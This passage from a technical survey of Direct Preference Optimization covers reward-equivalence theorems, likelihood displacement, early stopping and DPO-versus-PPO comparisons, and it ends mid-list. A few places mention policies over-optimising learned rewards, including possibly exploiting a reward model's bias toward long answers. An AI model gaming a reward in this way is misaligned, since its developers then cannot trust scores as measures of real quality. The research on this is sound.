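$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The potential here is $V^*$, the value of continuing optimally from a partial text, including the KL penalty. In the earlier example, a response earns 1 for ending with the correct name, and the reference policy succeeds 90% of the time after one opening word and 20% after another. If the two openings are equally likely and beta is 1, their implicit rewards are 0.27 and −0.37. The correct name then has an implicit reward of 0.07 after the first opening and 0.70 after the second, so the total is about 0.33 either way.

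The name is equally correct after both openings, but its implicit reward is ten times as large after the second because the reference policy was less likely to produce it there. Comparisons of whole responses cannot show which token the reward came from, since every reshaping of the reward gives the same preferences. The theorem therefore does not imply that DPO finds the tokens people objected to.

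Rafailov and colleagues offer qualitative evidence that a trained model's implicit rewards sometimes show which parts of a response are wrong. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, then changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The implicit rewards of a trained 2.8-billion-parameter model changed mainly at these two errors. They call for larger studies.

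Rafailov and colleagues also used the reshaping result to predict that searching for a high-reward response is equivalent to searching for a likely one under the DPO policy. On 256 summarisation prompts, keeping five candidate texts at each step raised win rates by 10 to 15 percentage points over ordinary generation. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell. They interpret this as over-optimisation of the learned reward. The theorem does not rule out this error because it concerns only the form of the reward.

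*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) proves an analogue of Theorem 1 that allows a broader kind of shift, with two rewards equivalent if they differ by any function of the prompt and the preceding tokens. The paper's loss, ADPO, applies the logistic function at each token position and then sums the results, whereas DPO sums the log ratios first.

Such a shift may not cancel out over a response. Adding 1 to the reward of whatever token follows "Jacob" would leave the next-token probabilities in ADPO's formulation unchanged, but it would raise the total reward of every response that begins with "Jacob", and so change the preference probabilities when the other response begins with "Cyril". ADPO's equivalence classes are therefore larger than DPO's, but rewards in the same class can imply different preferences.

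### Nearly the same theorem for a different loss

DPO's Theorem 1 states that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) proved the same statement for $\beta\log\pi$, without a reference policy. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, as in the later derivation of SimPO, which makes the optimal policy proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. The rest of the proof is the same as DPO's. In *Triple Preference Optimization*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) gave nearly the same theorem and also proved that each class has only one such member.

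For a finite set of responses, these results are DPO's theorem with a uniform reference policy. A version also holds for length-normalised scores. For some constant $c$, the probabilities $\pi(y)=\exp(|y|(r(y)-c)/\beta)$ add up to one, and the scores $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y)$ then differ between responses by the same amounts as the rewards $r(y)$. The table applies all three forms to the earlier example with responses A, B and C, using $\beta=1$. In the last column, C has two tokens and A and B have one each.

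| Response | Reward | DPO optimum | Reference-free optimum | Length-normalised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 43% | 24% | 29% |
| B | 0 | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| C | 2 | 47% | 67% | 61% |

Each policy exactly reproduces the same preference probabilities under its own scoring rule, but the policies would give users different answers. A theorem that every reward class has a representative cannot show which policy is best.

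DPO has one mathematical advantage over reference-free methods. If responses can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many of them, so for bounded rewards the sum of $\exp(r/\beta)$ diverges and the reference-free optimum does not exist. DPO avoids this problem because it weights each term by its reference probability, and these probabilities add up to one.

Liu and colleagues compared several reference policies by fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, using the best beta they found for each policy.

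| Reference policy | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| The starting model | 16.3% | 10.5% |
| None | 12.8% | n/a |
| The starting model without the prompt | 13.6% | n/a |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.4% | 11.2% |

Theorem 1 or its analogue applies to every trained model in the table, but one of them did worse than its starting model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong reference policy helps only when it resembles the model being trained.

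The reference-free run worked best with beta at 100. At that setting, the exact optimum gives a good 100-token answer half the probability only if its reward is about 115,000 higher than those of the $10^{500}$ alternatives. Training must therefore have stopped very far from the policy in the theorem.

Saeidi and colleagues reached the opposite ranking. Their method, TPO, beat DPO by up to 7 percentage points on Arena-Hard and 19 on GSM8K. But TPO adds supervised training on a third, "gold" response, which their reference-free theorem does not cover. Their main experiments with Llama 3 set beta to 0.01, which suggests that the gold responses provided much of the stability that the reference policy provides in DPO. Since the two papers prove almost the same theorem, their contradictory results are more likely due to their training recipes.

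### Changing which responses people compare

Developers also want the optimum to depend on what people prefer, not on which responses are in the dataset. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that DPO has this property in a tabular class if and only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

DPO's invariance requires preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. When almost all comparisons involve the same two responses, the optimum must match people's preference between those two. An optimum that was the same for every sampling distribution would therefore have to match every pair at once, which is possible only under Bradley-Terry. Invariance also requires realizability, since the pair counts changed the optimum of Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy even though the preferences in that example followed the Bradley-Terry model.

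The effect can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, A narrowly beats both B and C, but DPO ranks B first. With a uniform reference policy, DPO and IPO put A first only if C makes up less than about 2% of the sample.

The paper proves that no single sampling distribution puts the majority's favourite first for all possible preferences. However, for any given preferences with such a favourite, some distribution does. It can sample the favourite almost all the time, so that the favourite wins half its comparisons against itself while every other response wins less than half. A developer would need to know a lot about the preferences to choose that distribution. Even then, there are consistent majority orderings of four responses that no distribution recovers in full.

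IPO does preserve the order under any sampling distribution if preferences are strongly transitive, which means that for any three ranked responses, people prefer the first to the third at least as strongly as they prefer the first to the second or the second to the third. Bradley-Terry preferences meet this condition, but the size of IPO's gaps still depends on the sample. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, IPO increases the log-ratio of A to B by $0.054/\beta$ when 80% of the sampled responses are C, the worst one, and by $0.094/\beta$ when 80% are A. The paper proves, under an additional condition on the preferences, that sampling better responses more often widens such gaps.

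### Training on the model's own responses

This dependence can compound when developers train in rounds. Let $\lambda$ be the share of sampled responses that come from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed source. Let $\alpha$ set how far the reference policy moves toward the current one, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a complete replacement. With exact optimisation, a round of IPO gives

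$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\big(w_t(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $w_t(y)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against the responses sampled in that round.

Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+a$, and the reference policy and the fixed source are uniform. The uniform policy is then a resting point, but nearby policies oscillate around it without converging if

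$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With 73% preferences, a fixed reference and all samples from the current policy, training oscillates when beta is below 0.13. A second theorem guarantees convergence when beta is above 0.20. For DPO, the second term in the inequality is 16 times as large, so it oscillates when beta is below 0.53. If developers completely replace the reference each round and take at least some samples from the current policy, both methods oscillate at every beta.

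Preferences without cycles can lead to collapse instead. Suppose there are two responses, people prefer the first 73% of the time, and beta is 0.5. One round of IPO from a uniform reference gives the first response 61% of the probability. Repeated rounds raise its share to 99% if $\alpha$ is 0.9, and to 100% if $\alpha$ is 1. The sampling distribution makes no difference here, because the gap between the two win rates is always 0.23. The moving reference alone causes the collapse, since each round adds the same preference again. In the long run, the moving reference has the same effect as multiplying beta by $1-\alpha$.

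DPO behaves the same way under exact Bradley-Terry preferences. Its invariance to sampling holds in every round, but three rounds that each start from a new reference give the same policy as one round with a third of the beta. Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. Huang and colleagues recommend periodically resetting the reference policy because they want the highest reward. For a developer who wants the policy to reflect a 73–27 division of opinion, the resets would remove that division.

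The experiments in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* apply these exact updates to small tables of preferences and do not train a language model. The tables come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. For each pair among four responses, the experimenters picked a quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. They then ran IPO for 3,000 rounds. On average, raising $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ strengthened the oscillations when preferences were cyclic and concentrated the policy further when they were strongly transitive.

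Only 118 of the 7,497 sets of responses produced cycles, while 4,924 were strongly transitive. Even that count of cycles may be too high, because judging one pair on correctness and the next on verbosity can create a cycle that isn't in any annotator's overall preferences. Collapse therefore seems the more likely danger in practice, although developers who stop after a few rounds would see only partial collapse.

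## Does training reach the optimum the proofs describe?

An optimality theorem usually describes the policy that minimizes a loss, but engineers stop training before they reach it. They start from the reference policy and take gradient steps for one or a few passes through the data. Experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters suggest that these runs end far from the theoretical optimum and that further training often makes the answers worse.

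### How the gradient fades

Let $h$ again be the change in a pair's log-ratio since the start of training. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\nabla_\theta h$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta h$ gives the direction that makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$, and $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ sets the strength of the step. With $\beta = 0.1$, the strength starts at 0.05, when $h = 0$, and falls to 0.027 at $h = 10$ and 0.0007 at $h = 50$.

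The strength depends on how far the pair has moved, not on which response the policy now favours. Yang and colleagues pointed out this weakness.

Beta also multiplies the whole gradient, so lowering it slows training down. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out the consequences by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops once the strength drops below some tolerance $\tau$. The tolerance stands for gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting the strength equal to $\tau$ gives the stopping point

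$$h_{\mathrm{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

If beta is below $2\tau$, the gradient is under the tolerance from the start, so the policy hardly moves. The table compares the stopping point with the exact optimum for a 73% preference, using a tolerance of 0.0006, which is close to Kruzhilov's estimates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Beta | Predicted stopping point | Exact optimum |
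|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 10 |

In theory, a smaller beta always lets the policy move further from the reference. In Kruzhilov's runs, the KL divergence per token did rise from 0.54 to 0.83 as beta fell from 0.01 to 0.002, but it stayed close to zero at the smallest values of beta. These runs used plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide the effect, although Kruzhilov found a similar problem with AdamW when beta was very small.

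The loss depends only on the product $\beta h$, so it is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. A pair has a loss of 0.31 whether $\beta$ is 0.1 and $h$ is 10, or $\beta$ is 0.01 and $h$ is 100. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

Chen and colleagues tracked training by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This is stricter than contextual preference accuracy, which counts any improvement over the reference. The table shows results on the AlpacaFarm validation set. The ideal is the accuracy of the exact optimum, at the median of five values of beta.

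| Model | Probability used | Before DPO | After DPO | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Whole response | 41.5% | 42.1% | 99% |
| Zephyr 7B | Length-normalised | 54.5% | 54.3% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B | Whole response | 41.9% | 42.1% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B | Length-normalised | 53.2% | 53.4% | 97% |

DPO changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every row. Accuracy on whole responses is below 50% partly because annotators tend to choose longer responses, which have lower probabilities.

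The gap between the last two columns probably overstates how far each model stopped from its own optimum. Both models learned from UltraFeedback, but the ideal figures are calculated as if they had trained on the AlpacaFarm pairs. Some of the ideal figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. To avoid infinite ratios, Chen and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as 99.9%, so with beta at 10, the largest value they used, the optimum can raise a log-ratio by at most 0.69. That increase could lift Zephyr from 42% to its reported minimum of 90% only if nearly half of all pairs started with log-ratios between −0.69 and 0, yet log-ratios of whole responses often run to tens or hundreds.

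Chen and colleagues avoided both problems with a controlled experiment. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dialogue dataset, using three seeds for each, and measured accuracy on the training pairs. When the Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had still fallen steadily, mostly because the margins grew on pairs already ranked correctly.

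Their theorem on flipping a pair explains how this can happen. The policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when $h$ is at least $-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Since the loss falls as $h$ rises, this is the same as requiring

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(-\beta\,\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The loss on every pair starts at 0.69. With beta at 0.1, it must fall to 0.31 to correct a reference log-ratio of −10, to 0.007 for −50, and to 0.00005 for −100.

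One pair from the dataset shows how large the obstacle can be. The chosen response was a long paragraph of advice on choosing a VPN service, the rejected one was a two-word pleasantry, and the reference log-ratio was −458. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the loss on this pair was 3.05, well above its starting value of 0.69, so training had moved the pair in the wrong direction.

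IPO can leave a pair in the wrong order even at zero loss, because its target for $h$ is fixed at $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, training to zero loss adds exactly 5 to the log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected responses. A pair that starts with a margin of −3 finishes at 2, and its order becomes correct once its loss, which starts at 25, falls below 4. A pair that starts at −20 finishes at −15, still in the wrong order. Correcting it would take a $\beta$ below 0.025.

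One response is to give such pairs less weight. *FocalPO* (2025) gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, the reverse of DPO's weighting.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They define it as a drop in both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses over a training run. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same decline in chosen probability on test data.

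Some displacement is compatible with the exact optimum. In the report's first example, people prefer response A to response B, yet A's probability falls from 50% to 43% at the RLHF optimum because C is better still. There is also a general reason to expect a decline. If supervised fine-tuning has already taught the reference policy to produce responses like the chosen ones, their average log ratio is

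$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

which is negative for every policy except the reference itself. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues predicted a decline for this kind of reason.

This doesn't explain why the chosen response loses probability when a prompt has only one pair. In a tabular class, a DPO step on a single pair raises the logit of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$ by the same amount, so $y_w$ always becomes more likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the more general rule that a step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the current policy implies. A response that wins its only comparison always meets that condition. If its probability falls anyway, the cause must be that responses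 share parameters.

Razin and colleagues traced the effect to the last layer of the network. A language model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector, and the logit of each possible next token is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector, $W_z$. If both responses are single tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. This raises the logit of every token whose vector has a positive inner product with that direction, whether or not the token appeared in the data.

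Suppose a token's first coordinate measures agreement and its second measures emphasis, and annotators prefer "No" to "Never". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, −1). The table shows the effect of moving the hidden vector in that direction while the token vectors stay fixed.

| Token | Vector | Logit change per step | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
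| No | (−1, 0) | −1 | 85% | 69% | 24% |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −3 | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +1 | 5% | 30% | 76% |

The loss falls at each step because "No" gains on "Never", but most of the probability ends up on "Yes".

Real models behaved in much the same way. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but that probability shifted to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

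For longer responses, they derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the most displacement. Let $u_k$ be the hidden vector from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of a response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\Big\langle \sum_k u_k(y_w),\; \sum_k u_k(y_l)\Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k u_k(y_w)\Big\|^2$$

The derivation treats every hidden vector as a free parameter, assumes very small training steps and replaces mostly positive coefficients with ones. The score still predicted displacement despite these simplifications. Razin and colleagues trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. The chosen responses' log-probability always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance did not predict displacement in this test, although Pal and colleagues had suggested earlier in 2024 that displacement comes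 from pairs that differ by only a few edits.

In the most worrying results, DPO training that was meant to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues trained each model on pairs of responses it had generated itself. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another, much as in the example with "No" and "Never".

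Pairs of similar answers cause the most displacement, and a policy that already behaves well tends to produce such pairs. This complicates the advice from coverage theory to collect comparisons of the policy's own responses.

The simplest remedy, which Pal and colleagues and several others proposed, is to add a term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates further, and so did training on more distinct pairs from other models. Discarding 95% of the data may be acceptable for a narrow task like refusal, but it would be a serious loss in general training.

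Later studies confirm that the problem is common and that developers can reduce it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked 92,900 chosen summaries while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Many had lost much of their probability after one pass of DPO, and a modified loss, SquaredPO, reduced the decline. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to the updates that push rejected responses down, and changes the optimiser rather than the loss. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding a supervised term largely stopped the decline, although one model still showed a temporary dip.

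How much displacement matters depends on where the probability goes. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement may usually be harmless there. Mathematics leaves less room for error because few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers in which DPO tended to weaken mathematics or reasoning. But Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that a higher probability for chosen responses did not necessarily improve performance and could reduce it.

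### Does getting closer to the optimum help?

Measuring the distance between a large model and its exact optimum is difficult because the optimum's probabilities depend on $Z(x)$. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, found a way to sample from an approximation of the optimum without computing that sum or training the policy. Their method, QAlign, starts with a response $y$ from the fine-tuned model, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It accepts the new version $y'$ with probability

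$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y')-r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

and otherwise keeps the old one. $Z(x)$ cancels because only the ratio of two probabilities matters. If the process runs for long enough, its responses follow $\pi^*$.

They compared this with DPO on Tülu 3 8B, using a reward model that the Tülu developers had trained on their preference data. They generated 1,024 responses per question with each method and averaged the scores over five benchmarks.

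| Model | How the final answer was picked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | Highest reward | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned only | Majority vote | 62.3% |
| Fine-tuned only | QAlign, then majority vote | 67.1% |
| DPO | Majority vote | 65.6% |

The result suggests that the KL-penalised optimum is a better target than the policy DPO reached. The evidence is limited, though, because QAlign's lead came from two benchmarks, MATH500 and TruthfulQA, and DPO was slightly ahead on the other three. Faria and Smith also chose beta to make the sampler accept about half of its proposals, so the two methods probably had different target optima. Picking the response with the highest reward gave the worst score, so the KL penalty evidently matters.

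Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, compared the win rates of trained policies with those their exact optima should reach. They used Pythia 2.8B and a judge model that supplied both the training labels and the final scores. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and DPO with a large beta did about as well as predicted, but RLHF and DPO with a small beta fell well short.

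They then varied the RLHF objective, the value of beta and the source of the preference estimates. None of these choices predicted the win rate as well as the final training loss, even though some of the objectives had better optima in theory. So for reinforcement learning, getting closer to the optimum did seem to help.

Zhang and Ranganath proved that lowering the DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. One reason is poor coverage, discussed earlier. They also constructed cases in which a lower loss comes with a lower win rate even when the pairs are fresh samples from the current policy.

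### The case for stopping early

Chen and colleagues saw this divergence during a single pass of DPO on Pythia 2.8B. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same pattern in a more recent model family, where performance peaked and then declined as the models trained on more preference pairs.

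With one hard label per pair, the DPO loss has no finite minimum, so training produces a usable policy only if something halts it. One can therefore argue that direct alignment methods work because training stops before it reaches the optimum. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) supports this argument with a proof, in a simplified setting, that preference training improves on the starting model if it stops early enough.

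Kruzhilov's stopping rule makes it possible to calculate what kind of policy results. At the stopping point, $\sigma(-\beta h)$ equals $\tau/\beta$, so the policy treats each chosen response as one that people prefer with probability

$$1-\frac{\tau}{\beta}$$

With the tolerance at 0.0006, training stops when the fitted preference probability reaches 70% if beta is 0.002, 94% if it is 0.01 and 99.4% if it is 0.1. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as softening the labels, and it gives DPO a finite target. But the target is the same for every pair, whether people were nearly unanimous or almost evenly divided. The policy in the equivalence theorem depends on the true strength of each preference, so the stopped policy is a different one.

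Choosing when to stop training is also difficult. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the best win rate, and that higher losses often went with better win rates. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate, which requires generating and judging new responses throughout training. Shi and colleagues suggest watching for a fall in either the entropy or the total probability of the most likely next tokens, since both falls signalled declining performance in their experiments. Even with a reliable signal, there might be no single best stopping point, because *Olmo 3* found that performance on different tasks peaked after different amounts of training.

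## Did DPO match reinforcement learning, as the equivalence implies?

If DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, as the equivalence implies, then models trained with each method on the same preference pairs should perform about equally well. DPO performed slightly better in the original experiments, but reinforcement learning did better in most later comparisons. Work since 2024 suggests that the source of the training responses matters more than the choice of loss.

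### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs, including four PPO settings and four values of beta for DPO, they plotted each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly.

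That result is a success for DPO, but the equivalence predicts a tie. No policy can beat the optimum of the RLHF objective, so if PPO with the true reward had reached that optimum, DPO should not have beaten it. DPO's lead shows that PPO fell short of the optimum, although Rafailov and colleagues had normalised its rewards and tuned it beyond the standard implementation.

The second task was Reddit summarisation with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 54% of the time when the prompt mentioned concision and 47% when it didn't. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

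The third task, dialogue, had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it outperformed the base model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute, generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better, but this is only weak evidence of how it would compare with a well-trained PPO policy.

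### Independent tests in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that PPO did much better with three changes: normalising the advantages, which measure how much better a response did than expected; using larger batches; and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained one. They tested Code Llama 34B on introductory problems from the APPS coding benchmark, allowing five attempts at each. The model solved 38.6% before reinforcement learning, 18.0% after ordinary PPO and 44.4% after PPO with all three changes. DPO trained on the model's own programs reached 34.2%, which was better than ordinary PPO but worse than the improved version.

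The moving reference policy complicates the test because the equivalence theorem requires both methods to use the same fixed reference policy. But PPO had already reached 42.3% without a moving reference.

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Helpfulness in the table is relative to a model that the dataset's developers released.

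| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, four rounds on newly generated responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

DPO improved when the starting model was more familiar with the dataset. Once it trained on fresh responses, it matched PPO's safety but remained much less helpful than PPO.

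The most lopsided result came from CodeContests, a set of harder programming problems. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of them, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO lowered it to zero. However, PPO learned from test results on its own programs, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. The DPO model also wrote meaningless fragments of code, which suggests that its training run failed and the result is not typical.

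Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a closer test of the prediction. They trained Tulu 2 13B with both methods on the same labelled pairs from five datasets, then averaged the results of 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 points in safety, almost entirely because of one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where its safety score was 12 points higher.

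The 0.7-point gap is statistically significant but small. The choice of data mattered much more. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

Ivison and colleagues then increased the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters. The larger model was much better at picking the best of 16 responses, raising the gain over the fine-tuned model from 5.8 to 10.3 points. Yet the PPO policy's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that increase came from GSM8K, where its accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

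Their published training recipe recommends PPO with a large reward model and good synthetic preference data. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, DPO scored 64.1, PPO with a reward model of the same size scored 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 65.8. The paper's text describes DPO as better, but its results table shows the opposite. The result with the 70-billion-parameter reward model is less relevant to the equivalence, because that model can express functions that the policy cannot.

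### Fresh responses with the same loss

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and the responses they learn from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the responses by using the IPO loss in every run. The offline runs trained on a fixed set of pairs. The online runs trained on the policy's own latest responses, labelled by a preference model trained on the same fixed set. An 11-billion-parameter model was used in place of human judges, and most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

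Tang and colleagues found that online training gave higher win rates than offline training at the same KL divergence on four datasets, and that its best policies were also better. They tried several learning rates, values of beta and run lengths for offline training but only one configuration for online training, so the tuning favoured offline training.

They next saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. The offline policy therefore trained on the same responses and labels as the online one, in a different order. This barely improved the offline policy, except on Chatbot Arena data. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from the latest policy.

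Several other explanations also failed. Offline training on responses from a finished online policy improved only slightly on supervised fine-tuning, even though those responses were much better than the original ones. Offline policies were better than online ones at identifying the winning response in a pair, but they wrote worse responses. Replacing IPO with supervised training on the winning responses left a gap on most datasets.

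These results don't directly contradict DPO's equivalence theorem. IPO's optimum depends on which responses people compare, so online and offline IPO can have different optima even in theory.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with DPO itself. They also included Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used to train reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

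All the runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For every method, an answer checker supplied the rewards for mathematics and a reward model supplied them for general instructions. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model, while the other DPO runs periodically switched to responses from the latest version of the policy. GPT-4 judged the responses on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates.

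| Method | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| DPO, new responses every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| DPO, new responses every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

Training on fresh responses closed most of the gap. DPO then matched GRPO in mathematics and did better on both instruction-following benchmarks, although GRPO led on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. In mathematics, DPO did just as well when the policy generating its responses was updated only every 100 steps. Lanchantin and colleagues note that the policies may have exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers, which could have inflated the instruction-following scores. That would not explain the mathematics results.

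### Why would a reward model help?

When a reward model labels fresh responses, it adds no new human judgments. It learned from the same pairs as DPO and can only lose information about them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from this puzzle and first proves that the reward model should make no difference under ideal conditions.

Their simplest theorem leaves out the reference policy and rewards the policy for its entropy, $H(\pi)$. Suppose direct training on the pairs, with $\log\pi$ as the score, gives the policy $\hat\pi$. If the reward model can express exactly the same scores as the policy, then its best fit is $\log\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning on that reward maximises

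$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\hat\pi(y|x)] + H(\pi) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

which is highest when $\pi=\hat\pi$. The two-stage pipeline therefore returns the policy that direct training had already found, however few pairs there are. With a reference policy, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\hat\pi$ instead. A network might represent both of those policies but not their product, so the version for DPO needs a realizability assumption as well.

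Swamy and colleagues then tried to recreate these conditions with Pythia models on Reddit summarisation. The policy and reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. Both the offline and online runs used the DPO loss with identical settings. For the online runs, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The online policy's win rate was still 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and a second pass of offline training did not close the gap. Online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

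They tested several explanations:

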